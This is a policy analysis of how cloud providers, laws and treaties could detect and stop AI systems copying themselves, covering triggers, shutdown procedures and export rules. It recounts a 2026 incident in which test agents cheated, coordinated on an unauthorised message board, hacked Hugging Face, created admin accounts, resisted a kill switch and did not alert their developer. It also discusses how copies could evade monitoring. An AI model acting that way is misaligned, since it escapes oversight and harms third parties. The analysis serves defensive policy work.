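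The trigger works because a provider knows exactly how many servers it has rented to a customer and can compare that number with the declared maximum, without guessing what any program is. But customers would have an incentive to declare more than they need to avoid setting off the trigger, and the provider can't count several agents sharing one server. The provider could discourage inflated declarations by charging a small fee for reserved but unused capacity, or by asking for reasons when the declared number is several times the customer's normal use.

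### How secure are the providers themselves?

Account controls and monitoring depend on one customer being unable to get into another's machines. That wasn't the case at some neoclouds in 2026. Nanos and colleagues, who rate AI clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested 32 groups of servers at 25 providers between April and July. They looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years.

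On several systems, the testers could see information about other customers, and on some they could break out of the isolated share of a machine that the provider had assigned to them. In the worst case, they could run their own commands on another customer's servers, which they demonstrated on a second account of their own. The exposed information belonged to banks, universities, AI laboratories and one country's national intelligence agency, among others. Every affected provider either confirmed a repair in writing or let the testers verify it within 90 days.

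Nanos and colleagues describe the worst failures as individual cases, so the test doesn't show how common they are. But the general standard of maintenance is worrying. Only a handful of the providers automatically tracked new security warnings, and most of the rest updated their software on a fixed schedule, once a month or less often.

The most direct danger for a replication rule is a copy that never opens an account. An agent that can get from its own server into another customer's could run a copy there at that customer's expense. Both customers would already have passed the identity check, and the copy would not exceed any limit if it used chips the other customer had already rented. It would have plenty of chips to use, because Nanos and colleagues found in one provider's records that many customers' chips were idle. An idle chip that suddenly starts running a model is at least a clear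 signal to anyone monitoring for it.

Closing the account might not remove the copy either. Some providers passed machines from one customer to the next without reinstalling all the software. A rule that relies on providers to remove copies would have to require a complete reinstall, including on any small computers built into the network equipment.

Weak security also makes monitoring risky. One provider kept the measurements for all its customers in a single system, and testers could read every record with the access key behind their own dashboard. The records included chip use, project names and the number of requests customers' models received. If a rule required providers to collect more of this information, an intruder could learn more from it, perhaps including which chips were idle.

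Companies that host models face the same problem, since many of them rent their servers from neoclouds. One well-known seller of access to open-weight models was a customer on an insecure system. An intruder there could have read other people's requests and possibly changed the model's answers. Many agents carry out whatever commands the model returns, so an intruder who changed the answers could take over agents that had been behaving properly.

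The largest AI companies protect themselves by renting bare-metal servers and giving the provider very little access to their systems. This is sensible, but it means providers can measure less about the customers with the most capable models. Better security at the providers would give these companies less reason to limit access. Heim and colleagues proposed stricter security standards for providers whose machines can train the most advanced models. A replication rule would have to extend such standards to much smaller providers, and should do so before requiring them to collect more data about their customers.

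## Who may switch off a suspect workload, and how quickly?

A compute provider can stop a server in seconds, and its contract with the customer usually gives it the right to do so, but no current law appears to require it to act just because a workload is an AI system copying itself. Most of the delay comes before the shutdown, while people work out what the workload is and who owns it.

### From alarm to shutdown

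Suppose a logistics firm has told its provider that it will run at most 20 AI servers. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a program using the firm's own access key rents two more, sends each a large file and starts a model on both. This puts the firm above its declared maximum and sets off an alarm.

An employee of the provider first checks the bills, traffic records and sign-in history. The provider keeps these for its own business, so nobody else has to approve the search. The most likely cause of delay is that nobody is on duty. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model library, over a weekend in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches an employee within minutes, any day of the week.

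Next, the provider saves a copy of the two servers' disks and, if it can, of their memory, whose contents are lost when a machine loses power. The customer's contract may permit this for security purposes, and American police can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they apply for a court order. Handing the files over is harder, because the US Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of customers' files without consent or a legal order, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. If the servers did hold a full copy, the saved files include working weights, so the provider should encrypt them and restrict access. OpenAI (2026) did this with the unreleased model involved in the July attack.

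Safety filters on commercial AI models can also delay the analysis. When Hugging Face tried to study the attack with these models, the filters blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A provider that hasn't prepared such a model beforehand could lose a lot of time.

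Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a workload immediately if the customer doesn't pay, breaks the rules of use or endangers other people's systems. An AI copy that attacks other computers clearly meets these conditions, but one that pays its bills and harms nobody may not. The provider can usually end that customer's contract without giving a reason, but often only after weeks of notice. Providers could avoid this delay without waiting for a law by listing unapproved AI self-replication in their contracts as a ground for immediate suspension.

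The shutdown has to work from outside the suspect machine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that didn't respond to a "kill switch", got past several other safeguards and kept running until somebody stopped it manually. A provider can disconnect a server from the network without relying on the agent's software.

A call to the customer may settle the matter in a minute, because the firm's engineer can say whether they recognise the two servers. But at night the call may go unanswered, and email is a poor substitute if an AI agent manages the firm's inbox.

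The warning also changes the customer's legal position. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, explains that this would be difficult if an agent broke into other systems in a way its operator couldn't have expected. Evidence that the operator had ignored earlier warnings could make it easier. The warning should also state that the provider withdraws permission to use its machines. In a civil case against the AI company Perplexity, Amazon won a preliminary injunction largely because Perplexity's AI browser had allegedly kept entering customer accounts after Amazon revoked its access. The injunction is on hold during an appeal.

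Finally, the provider warns the authorities and other providers. It can report a suspected crime much as any victim can. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it about the agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. The law is less clear on warning competitors, because contracts and privacy laws protect the most useful details, which are the customer's name, payment records and network addresses.

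### Does any law oblige a provider to act?

Providers must obey court orders, and hosting companies in the European Union can lose their protection from liability if they ignore a notice about illegal content. But an AI copy isn't illegal merely because no human approved it, since replication bans are still proposals. These laws apply once the copy does something unlawful, such as breaking into a server.

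The main US bill on shutdowns is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow down or stop them, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November.

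The bill would cover few replicas. It would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train, and an operator that offers such a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Incidents during structured testing don't count. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the case that prompted it. A developer could use its shutdown power against agent-only copies that call its model, but it couldn't switch off a stolen or downloaded model on somebody else's server. An order to do that would have to go to the company renting out the server.

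A draft bill that Anthropic supports would create a slower process. According to Tom's Hardware, an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report a grave danger to the Commerce Department, which would then have to convince a federal judge. That may suit decisions about releasing a model, but it is too slow for a model that is already copying itself.

American politicians also disagree about who should control a shutdown. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, Senator John Kennedy says he wants the companies that own the models to control it and opposes giving the power to any government. On rented computers, the provider's staff would have to carry out the shutdown either way, so the disagreement is about whether an authority could order them to act against their own judgment. A replication ban would need that power for providers that would rather keep a paying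 customer.

### How long it took in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is a well-documented example of how long companies can take to stop AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

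The published accounts don't show self-replication. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, and on Hugging Face's servers the agents ran a small program that fetched their commands, not a copy of an agent or its model. The delays are still informative, because a company would need similar monitoring and decisions to stop a replica.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server, July 11 | Hugging Face's public disclosure, July 16 | 5 days |
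| The same leak | The alarm that started OpenAI's investigation, July 19 | 8 days 7 hours |
| The same leak | OpenAI's finding that its own agents were probably responsible, July 20 | 9 days |
| OpenAI's alarm, July 19 | Shutdown of the last version found from the same model family, July 29 | 10 days |

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, in the week of July 13, through monitoring that uses AI to sort security signals. Its staff closed the entry point and replaced the stolen credentials. Their response may not be the only reason the attack ended, because Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already stopped on July 12, for reasons they couldn't establish.

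Hugging Face could lock the agents out but couldn't switch them off, because they were running at OpenAI and nobody at Hugging Face knew whose they were. OpenAI could have switched them off but didn't know they had attacked anyone. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies connected their investigations three days later. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The same storage account had turned up in both investigations.

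OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, well before the July discovery in Nanos and colleagues' timeline. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that it could continue. After an outage on July 4, the company repaired the affected system and restarted the tests within three days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

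The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but at 16:48 an agent could still create a new administrator account in OpenAI's systems. Staff removed 22 such accounts in the first hours of July 20. By July 23, they believed they had shut down every workload using that family of models, but six days later they found and stopped one more version.

The chain included one compute provider, the AI cloud company Modal. From July 9, agents used a workload there that a Modal customer had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer said the company's own platform was not at fault (Reuters, quoted in Willison, 2026).

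Under a stricter rule, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule would have made the doubts of June 27 a reason to stop the test. At the pace of Palisade's experiment, an AI would usually need more than 30 minutes to make one more copy, but it could make 221 in the 8 days and 7 hours before OpenAI's alarm.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the company's response, so this is OpenAI's own assessment. Compute providers couldn't simply adopt the same system, because it reads the models' written reasoning, which providers normally can't see.

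### Warning the other providers

Switching off one copy achieves little if others keep running elsewhere. Suppose five providers each host one copy, and each copy makes another every 54 minutes. One provider switches off its copy, but the other four don't hear about it until a day later. By then their four copies would have made 104 more, for a total of 108, even if none of the new copies replicated.

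Agents can also leave access behind for others. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. A warning should therefore list the keys and accounts to block as well as the customer to look for.

A shared alert channel would need someone at every provider who can answer at any hour and has the authority to suspend an account. Alerts would have to include details that other providers can search for, such as payment records, network addresses and digital fingerprints of files. The channel would also have to verify who sent each alert, because otherwise a competitor or an AI agent could use a false one to shut down an innocent firm.

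The channel shouldn't depend on the providers' ordinary email or chat. During the July attack, agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. An agent that can read a warning may move before anyone acts on it. For the same reason, providers that know of several copies should agree on a time to suspend them all at once, unless waiting would let the copies do serious harm.

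Companies will share more information if the law protects them. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, but Congress let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025. A replication rule would need lasting protection, and that protection should explicitly cover warnings about unapproved copies that haven't attacked anyone.

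Existing rules on harmful content and security incidents set very different deadlines.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal rule | A severe alert that staff can't dismiss | 30 minutes to pause the activity |
| EU regulation on terrorist content | A removal order from a national authority | 1 hour to remove the content |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | A provider learns of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |
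| US Take It Down Act | A valid request from a person shown in an intimate image | 48 hours to remove the image |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | A covered incident | 15 days to report it |

The one-hour rule for terrorist content is the best model for a replication rule, but the hour starts only after an authority has decided that the material is unlawful. A provider warned by a competitor would have to judge the case itself. A public authority could speed this up by running the channel for these warnings and checking the first report. Once it had confirmed the report, it would send every other provider an order.

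Botnets, networks of hijacked computers under common control, resemble a family of copies more closely, but dismantling them has often taken much longer. In January 2021, after a long investigation, authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, one of the largest botnets. The malicious program stayed on infected computers until a police update removed it in April. Emotet had central servers that authorities could seize. Agent-only copies have a similar weak point in the company that hosts their model, but full copies can each run independently.

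### Shutting down the wrong customer

Faster shutdowns will cause more mistakes. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a provider that immediately suspended every account flagged under the narrow trigger would stop eight copies and interrupt about 20 legitimate businesses. One of these might be a hospital that had just added servers to read scans.

Mistakenly cutting off a cloud customer can do serious harm, even when AI isn't involved. In May 2024, a configuration mistake at Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than half a million members couldn't reach their accounts for about a week. The fund recovered partly because it had backups with another company. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* warns that a sudden AI shutdown could also disrupt businesses overnight if the standards for using it are unclear.

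Providers can avoid much of this harm by starting with the mildest measure that stops the copying. The logistics firm's provider could immediately block the account from renting more machines and disconnect the two new servers, while leaving the other 20 running. If the alarm was false, the firm would lose some extra capacity for an hour. The provider would suspend the whole account only if the copying continued or the customer couldn't explain it, and would delete nothing until an investigator had saved the evidence. Hospitals and similar customers could register their essential services in advance.

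IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the software vendor or the customer's head of technology should decide. The customer is the better choice if it can be reached, because it can stop one agent without disrupting anything else. But the provider shouldn't need the customer's permission to stop a workload from growing, since the customer may be unavailable or may have wanted the copies.

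A suspended customer needs a quick appeal to somebody who didn't make the decision to suspend. A few hours would be a reasonable limit for deciding an appeal from an essential service, and a day might be enough for most others. A provider could suspend an account on its own authority for perhaps three days, after which it would need an order from a court or regulator. Most innocent customers would be back online long before then, so the courts would see only the disputed cases.

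If a provider risks a lawsuit for every wrongful suspension but no penalty for ignoring an alert, it will tend to wait. Its contracts usually limit what customers can claim, often to a credit on the bill, but hospital patients and other outsiders never signed those contracts. A law could grant immunity to providers that had reasonable grounds, chose a proportionate measure, contacted the customer promptly and kept records. It should also fine those that ignored a verified alert. Full immunity would go too far, because a provider could then suspend customers carelessly or use a supposed AI alarm to get rid of an unwelcome one.

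### If the providers don't stop it

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which AI agents outside human control carried out a worldwide cyberattack. In four sessions, participants played senior officials advising the US president. They wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, so they considered it essential to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought current capabilities would be insufficient. Participants said that if an AI agent was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agent had already spread so far.

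These are opinions about an invented scenario, in which the spread was part of the design, but the difficulty of identifying an attacker is real. When Hugging Face disclosed the incident, it still didn't know which model had attacked it. The answer came four days later, from a company that was willing to admit responsibility. A hostile government or criminal group would be unlikely to do the same. A provider can disconnect a server that is attacking others without knowing who is behind it, but a government has to know before it retaliates against another country.

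*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), another RAND paper, by Michael Vermeer, who also co-wrote the exercise report, examines three last resorts for governments: disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, shutting down the internet worldwide, and sending specialised AI systems to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer doubted that any of them would be effective. The first two would also cut off hospitals, payments and emergency services on an enormous scale, and a worldwide internet shutdown would stop providers from warning one another. If these are the alternatives, governments should be willing to accept some brief wrongful suspensions while there are still few copies.

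## How far do provider controls reach across borders?

The copies in the Palisade experiment appeared in four countries in less than three hours. A government can order a shutdown only if it has some power over the company running the server, so a ban enforced by one country would mostly push copies to other countries. States can extend their reach by regulating their own providers wherever those companies operate and by attaching conditions to chip sales to foreign providers.

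### Companies and chips

A state's power over its own companies is the more direct of the two. An American law could require Amazon to check its customers in Frankfurt or Mumbai, because a US court can fine the parent company. The CLOUD Act of 2018 already requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid order, even when the servers are abroad. Such laws cover a lot of the market. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of European cloud revenue. But these laws don't cover a Malaysian company that built its own data centre.

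The Malaysian company probably uses Nvidia chips, though, and the US government can block or set terms for their sale to the company.

In 2023, Egan and Heim thought that controlling cloud access was more precise than controlling chips. A seller can't take back a chip or limit how much the buyer uses it, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing power each customer uses and suspend access at any time. They also hoped customer checks would close a gap in the export rules, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them.

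It makes sense to prefer provider controls to conditions on chips for a replication ban, which depends on shutting systems down quickly. But provider controls work abroad only if the foreign provider cooperates or its government forces it to. Conditions on chips are slower and cruder, but they give an outside government some influence when neither is willing. The United States now uses that influence to make foreign data centres check their customers.

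### The American rule of November 2026

The rule with the 12,000,000 TPP threshold took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the government's current term for AI. After Washington restricted sales of AI chips to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips as data centres there began renting computing power to Chinese companies (National Law Review, 2026).

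The main provision, section 744.24 of the US export regulations, concerns foreign data centres that serve companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, these companies with more than the equivalent of about 758 H100 chips. Linked sites count together towards this threshold, even if the link is only digital.

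"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. To show it lacked such knowledge, a supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls those customers. The supplier also has to keep records of this information, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

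The bureau therefore doesn't need jurisdiction over a Malaysian data centre to get an answer from its operator, because an operator that refuses will struggle to buy more chips. But the answer may be false, and the supplier checking it has a financial interest in making the sale.

The rule also covers chips that are already in use. Suppose an operator in Johor bought chips to serve local universities and now wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. The operator needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. WilmerHale explains that the bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips stay in the same rack. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients about this requirement in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

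This may be the rule's most useful legal idea for a replication ban. A customer's approved workload can become an unapproved one without any chips moving, so a control that applied only at the border would not cover the change.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). WilmerHale notes that the text doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. The threat seems to be the loss of access to new chips, which may be enough to make an operator comply if it has to keep its equipment current.

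The bureau can also tell an individual company that specified shipments need a licence. A government enforcing a replication ban could use the same power to stop supplies to one careless data centre without changing the rule for everyone.

### Two customers in Kuala Lumpur

Suppose two companies each rent 800 H100 chips from a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. A Chinese retailer uses its chips for a customer-service chatbot, while a Dutch company's agent has begun filling the company's chips with unapproved copies of itself. The retailer's Chinese headquarters trigger section 744.24, but the agent's copies don't, unless the Dutch company is working for a company from one of the listed countries.

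The licence requirement has one exemption based on how the chips are used. If the retailer used them only to recommend products, the supplier could file a report about the arrangement instead of getting a licence. Holland & Knight quotes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, so a chatbot wouldn't qualify. A similar declaration would be a weak safeguard against replication, because the company making it may not know what its agent has started.

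The rule doesn't apply if the Chinese retailer rents its chips in Virginia because, as National Law Review explains, chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported. The US government proposed identity checks for its own cloud companies in 2024 but never finalised them, so it now expects data centres in Malaysia to know more about their customers' owners than it expects of data centres in Virginia.

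A replication rule could still use most of this machinery, but suppliers would instead ask whether a data centre checks everyone who rents AI chips, records how many copies each customer has declared, and can suspend a workload at night. A data centre that refused to answer would face the same consequences as it does now. The licence would depend on the quality of the data centre's controls rather than the customer's nationality or the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

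Even then, the chip conditions would not cover agent-only copies on ordinary servers or chips that a country makes without US technology. They would cover many foreign-made chips, because the bureau kept a rule that applies to chips that depend on US technology, even after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign server.

The November rule removes one control that could have helped enforce a replication ban. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, had added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. If such a model had installed a full copy of itself in Jakarta, the transfer could have counted as an unlicensed export, whatever the reason for the copying. The loss is limited, because the control never covered open-weight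 models and someone would still have had to detect the transfer.

The repeal also ends a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) introduced the scheme to create "trusted ecosystems" for AI chips. An approved data centre could have received chips without a separate licence for each shipment. A replication treaty could offer the same reward to data centres with good account controls, which would give their owners a commercial reason to invest in those controls.

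### The dispute over earlier business

The bureau has also reinterpreted a rule from October 2023, which required a licence to ship AI chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. Many companies took this to mean chips that the entity would receive. The bureau now claims that the rule "is not, and has never been" so narrow, and that it also covered chips for a data centre elsewhere if a Chinese company bought them or was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing. It advises companies that violated the rule to report themselves.

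Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past projects "contestable". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, a position it confirmed in 2014. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that the bureau later clarified that genuine data-centre operators didn't have to stop using their chips.

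The bureau's position has some basis, because its old opinions concerned renting out computers, whereas the 2023 rule concerned shipping chips. A supplier that sent chips to a data centre built for a single Chinese customer might well have shipped them "for" that customer. But companies could reasonably have relied on the published opinions, and punishing them now would seem unfair.

The dispute matters for a ban on self-replication because the ban would depend on providers handing over records and reporting their own mistakes. Providers will be reluctant to do so if an agency might later reinterpret an old rule and use those records against them. A treaty should therefore set the date its duties take effect and protect companies that report in good faith.

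Congress could settle the question of authority for the future. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill would let the government restrict access to AI chips through cloud services. The bureau had supported it, apparently because officials thought they needed the extra power. According to WilmerHale, the bill was still not law on 18 November. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Without it, a court might uphold the conditions on shipments but strike down those on the rental service.

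### American conditions inside China

The January 2026 rule on chips such as Nvidia's H200 extends customer checks into China by requiring the buyer to screen its remote users. Before the rule, officials refused export licences for these chips by default. The rule also limits a supplier's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

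A Chinese cloud company that accepts these terms promises to check its customers to American standards, although no Chinese law requires it to. Commercial pressure can evidently extend a provider's duties into a rival state. A replication ban could add another condition, such as requiring the company to suspend any AI copies beyond the maximum a customer has declared.

Checking whether the company keeps its promise is harder. US officials need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to inspect a Chinese buyer. Under a policy from October 2022, the bureau can put a company on its Unverified List if the company's government prevents an inspection for 60 days. After another 60 days, the bureau can begin moving the company to the Entity List, which cuts the company off from most American technology. This puts some pressure on a buyer that has diverted chips, but an unapproved copy could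 be gone well before an inspector arrives.

### What the EU and China require at home

The European Union has no general rule requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The Digital Services Act makes online marketplaces identify the traders who sell through them, but that duty doesn't extend to companies that rent out servers.

A recital in the EU's AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the possible risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. Recitals explain the law but create no duties. The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce such risks, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies that rent out the computers have no matching duty to look for copies.

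Since August 2026, an authority in one EU member state has been able to order a hosting company in another to produce data such as customer records within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. These orders are for criminal cases, so states would have to make unapproved replication a crime before investigators could use them to trace a copy not linked to any other crime.

China is much stricter about identifying customers. Its Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, requires providers to obtain a customer's real identity before supplying cloud services or hosting a server. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. China's main rules on generative AI apply to companies offering AI services to the public, which may have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Those rules don't cover companies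 that only rent out machines.

| | Must providers verify cloud customers? | Must providers look for AI systems that copy themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general duty at home; chip suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers' owners | No |
| European Union | No general duty | No, though developers of the most powerful models must assess the risk |
| China | Yes, including cloud customers | No |

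A treaty could therefore build on existing practice for identity checks, at least in China, but would have to create the duties concerning AI copies almost from scratch. Strict identity checks don't make a state more willing to share the results with foreigners. China's real-name rules serve domestic policing, and Beijing and Washington would probably be equally reluctant to share such records with each other.

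### Common minimum duties

A replication treaty would bind states, which would then pass laws imposing a potentially short list of common duties on their providers. Providers would check each customer's identity before renting out AI chips, record the customer's declared maximum number of copies, and block further growth if the customer exceeded it. They would also answer verified alerts at any hour and keep evidence for investigators. Companies that host models would have equivalent duties, because agent-only copies depend on them.

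Countries with few data centres would have to join as well. Building a large data centre takes years, but a small provider can rent space in an existing building and open much sooner. If ten countries adopted the duties and an eleventh advertised anonymous AI servers, some customers would move there. The other ten could then refuse to sell chips to the eleventh.

A treaty would also make it easier for providers to share information lawfully. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with European or national law, but it allows requests based on an international agreement. With a treaty in place, a European provider could answer a foreign request for records that it now has to resist, under agreed safeguards.

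### Grading one another's controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) offers a model for checking whether states do what they promised. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes 40 recommendations, which more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow, although no treaty obliges them to. Experts from other countries study a state's laws, visit for about two weeks to question officials and banks, and grade both the rules and how well they work. The FATF can put states with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business there.

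A team like those that carry out FATF evaluations could establish whether a country has a law on unapproved copies and a regulator with enough staff to enforce it. The team could also ask how many workloads providers had suspended and follow a few cases from alarm to appeal. This method would help identify weak regulators, but it wouldn't help find copies while they are running, because a full FATF evaluation takes more than a year.

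The record also suggests that powerful states can tolerate poor ratings. In 2016, the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership but never put it on the grey list. A replication body would face a more severe version of this problem. Its penalties would work on countries that need foreign chips and cloud services, but the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, could more easily ignore them.

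The United States already grades other countries' export controls unilaterally. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Officials reviewing an application consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the bureau. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions or a lower export status. Mutual evaluation would at least let those countries help write the criteria and grade the United States too.

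### Test purchases

Inspectors could learn more about everyday practice by posing as customers. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman did this by emailing about 3,700 incorporation firms in 182 countries and asking them to set up a company whose owner would stay hidden, which international standards forbid. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it didn't ask for any. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules better than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Inspectors who relied on reputation or the text of the law would probably have ranked them the other way round.

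To test a compute provider, a tester would apply for an AI server with incomplete or inconsistent documents and record whether the provider granted access. If a provider wrongly accepts a share *q* of such applications, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a provider that wrongly accepts 5 per cent, this chance falls below 5 per cent after 59 tests. At the November price, renting one H100 for an hour in each test would cost about $174 in total. Testing all 34 providers in the October price survey would cost about $5,900, plus a good deal more for staff.

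A second kind of test would check the monitoring. The tester would open a properly verified account, declare a maximum of two servers, and run a harmless program that tried to rent a third. Inspectors would measure how long the provider took to block the request and call the emergency contact. Repeating the test on a Sunday night would show whether staff were on duty outside business hours.

The treaty would have to permit these purchases explicitly, because giving a company false documents may be fraud in many countries. Testers would also need varied payment methods and addresses, or providers would soon recognise them. Even a perfect result would cover only accounts that the public can open.

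### Audits of records

Auditors could compare three figures for each data centre: how many AI chips it has, how much electricity it uses, and how many chip-hours it has billed. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose the first two, according to The Vanguard USA. The November rule also creates some of this information, because chips for American-headquartered companies in the five newly restricted countries need no licence if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports of the quantity, type and destination of the chips.

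Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which can supply 240,000 chip-hours a day. The operator bills customers for 180,000, but the centre's electricity use suggests that the chips were busy for about 220,000. The unbilled 40,000 chip-hours are enough to run 208 eight-chip servers all day. The operator might be using them itself, which the auditors could check, or it might be hiding a customer.

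The method is too coarse to find a single copy. A 1 per cent error in the estimate is 2,200 chip-hours a day, enough to run eleven one-server copies. Auditors could look for smaller cases by randomly sampling alarms and checking how the provider responded to each.

A provider could rewrite its records before the auditors arrived. To make such changes detectable, each provider could send the treaty body a digital fingerprint of its log every evening. The fingerprint is a short number, calculated from the file, that reveals nothing useful about the contents but almost certainly changes if anybody alters them. Auditors could later check the log against the fingerprint without foreign officials keeping a copy of the customer list. This would expose later changes, but not entries that were false from the start.

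### A government's own agents

A government that wants its own agencies to use self-copying agents may not have to break the treaty. If the ban covers only copies that no human has approved, an intelligence chief could approve a million in advance. Each method of checking also has a gap that a government could use:

| Method | What another state could learn | How a government could shelter its own agents |
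|---|---|---|
| Questions from chip suppliers | Whether a data centre can account for its customers' owners | Buy chips through a contractor that answers on the agency's behalf |
| Mutual evaluation | Whether the laws, the regulator and the procedures work | Keep military and intelligence sites out of the visit |
| Test purchases | Whether ordinary sign-ups and alarms work | Use special contracts that the public can't obtain |
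| Audits of records | Whether chips, electricity and bills agree, and how the provider handled alarms | Enter the agency as one verified customer and classify the details |

Some cloud providers, including Amazon and Microsoft, already run separate classified clouds for American intelligence agencies. No government would let foreign inspectors see what runs there, and few states with large intelligence services would sign a treaty that demanded it.

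A narrower exemption might be acceptable. Each government would declare its exempt sites and the number of AI chips at each, without describing the work, and its AI agents would have to stay at those sites. Setting up a copy on a commercial provider's machine or in another country would be a violation, whoever had approved it. The country that found the copy would have the evidence on its own territory and wouldn't need to inspect a secret data centre.

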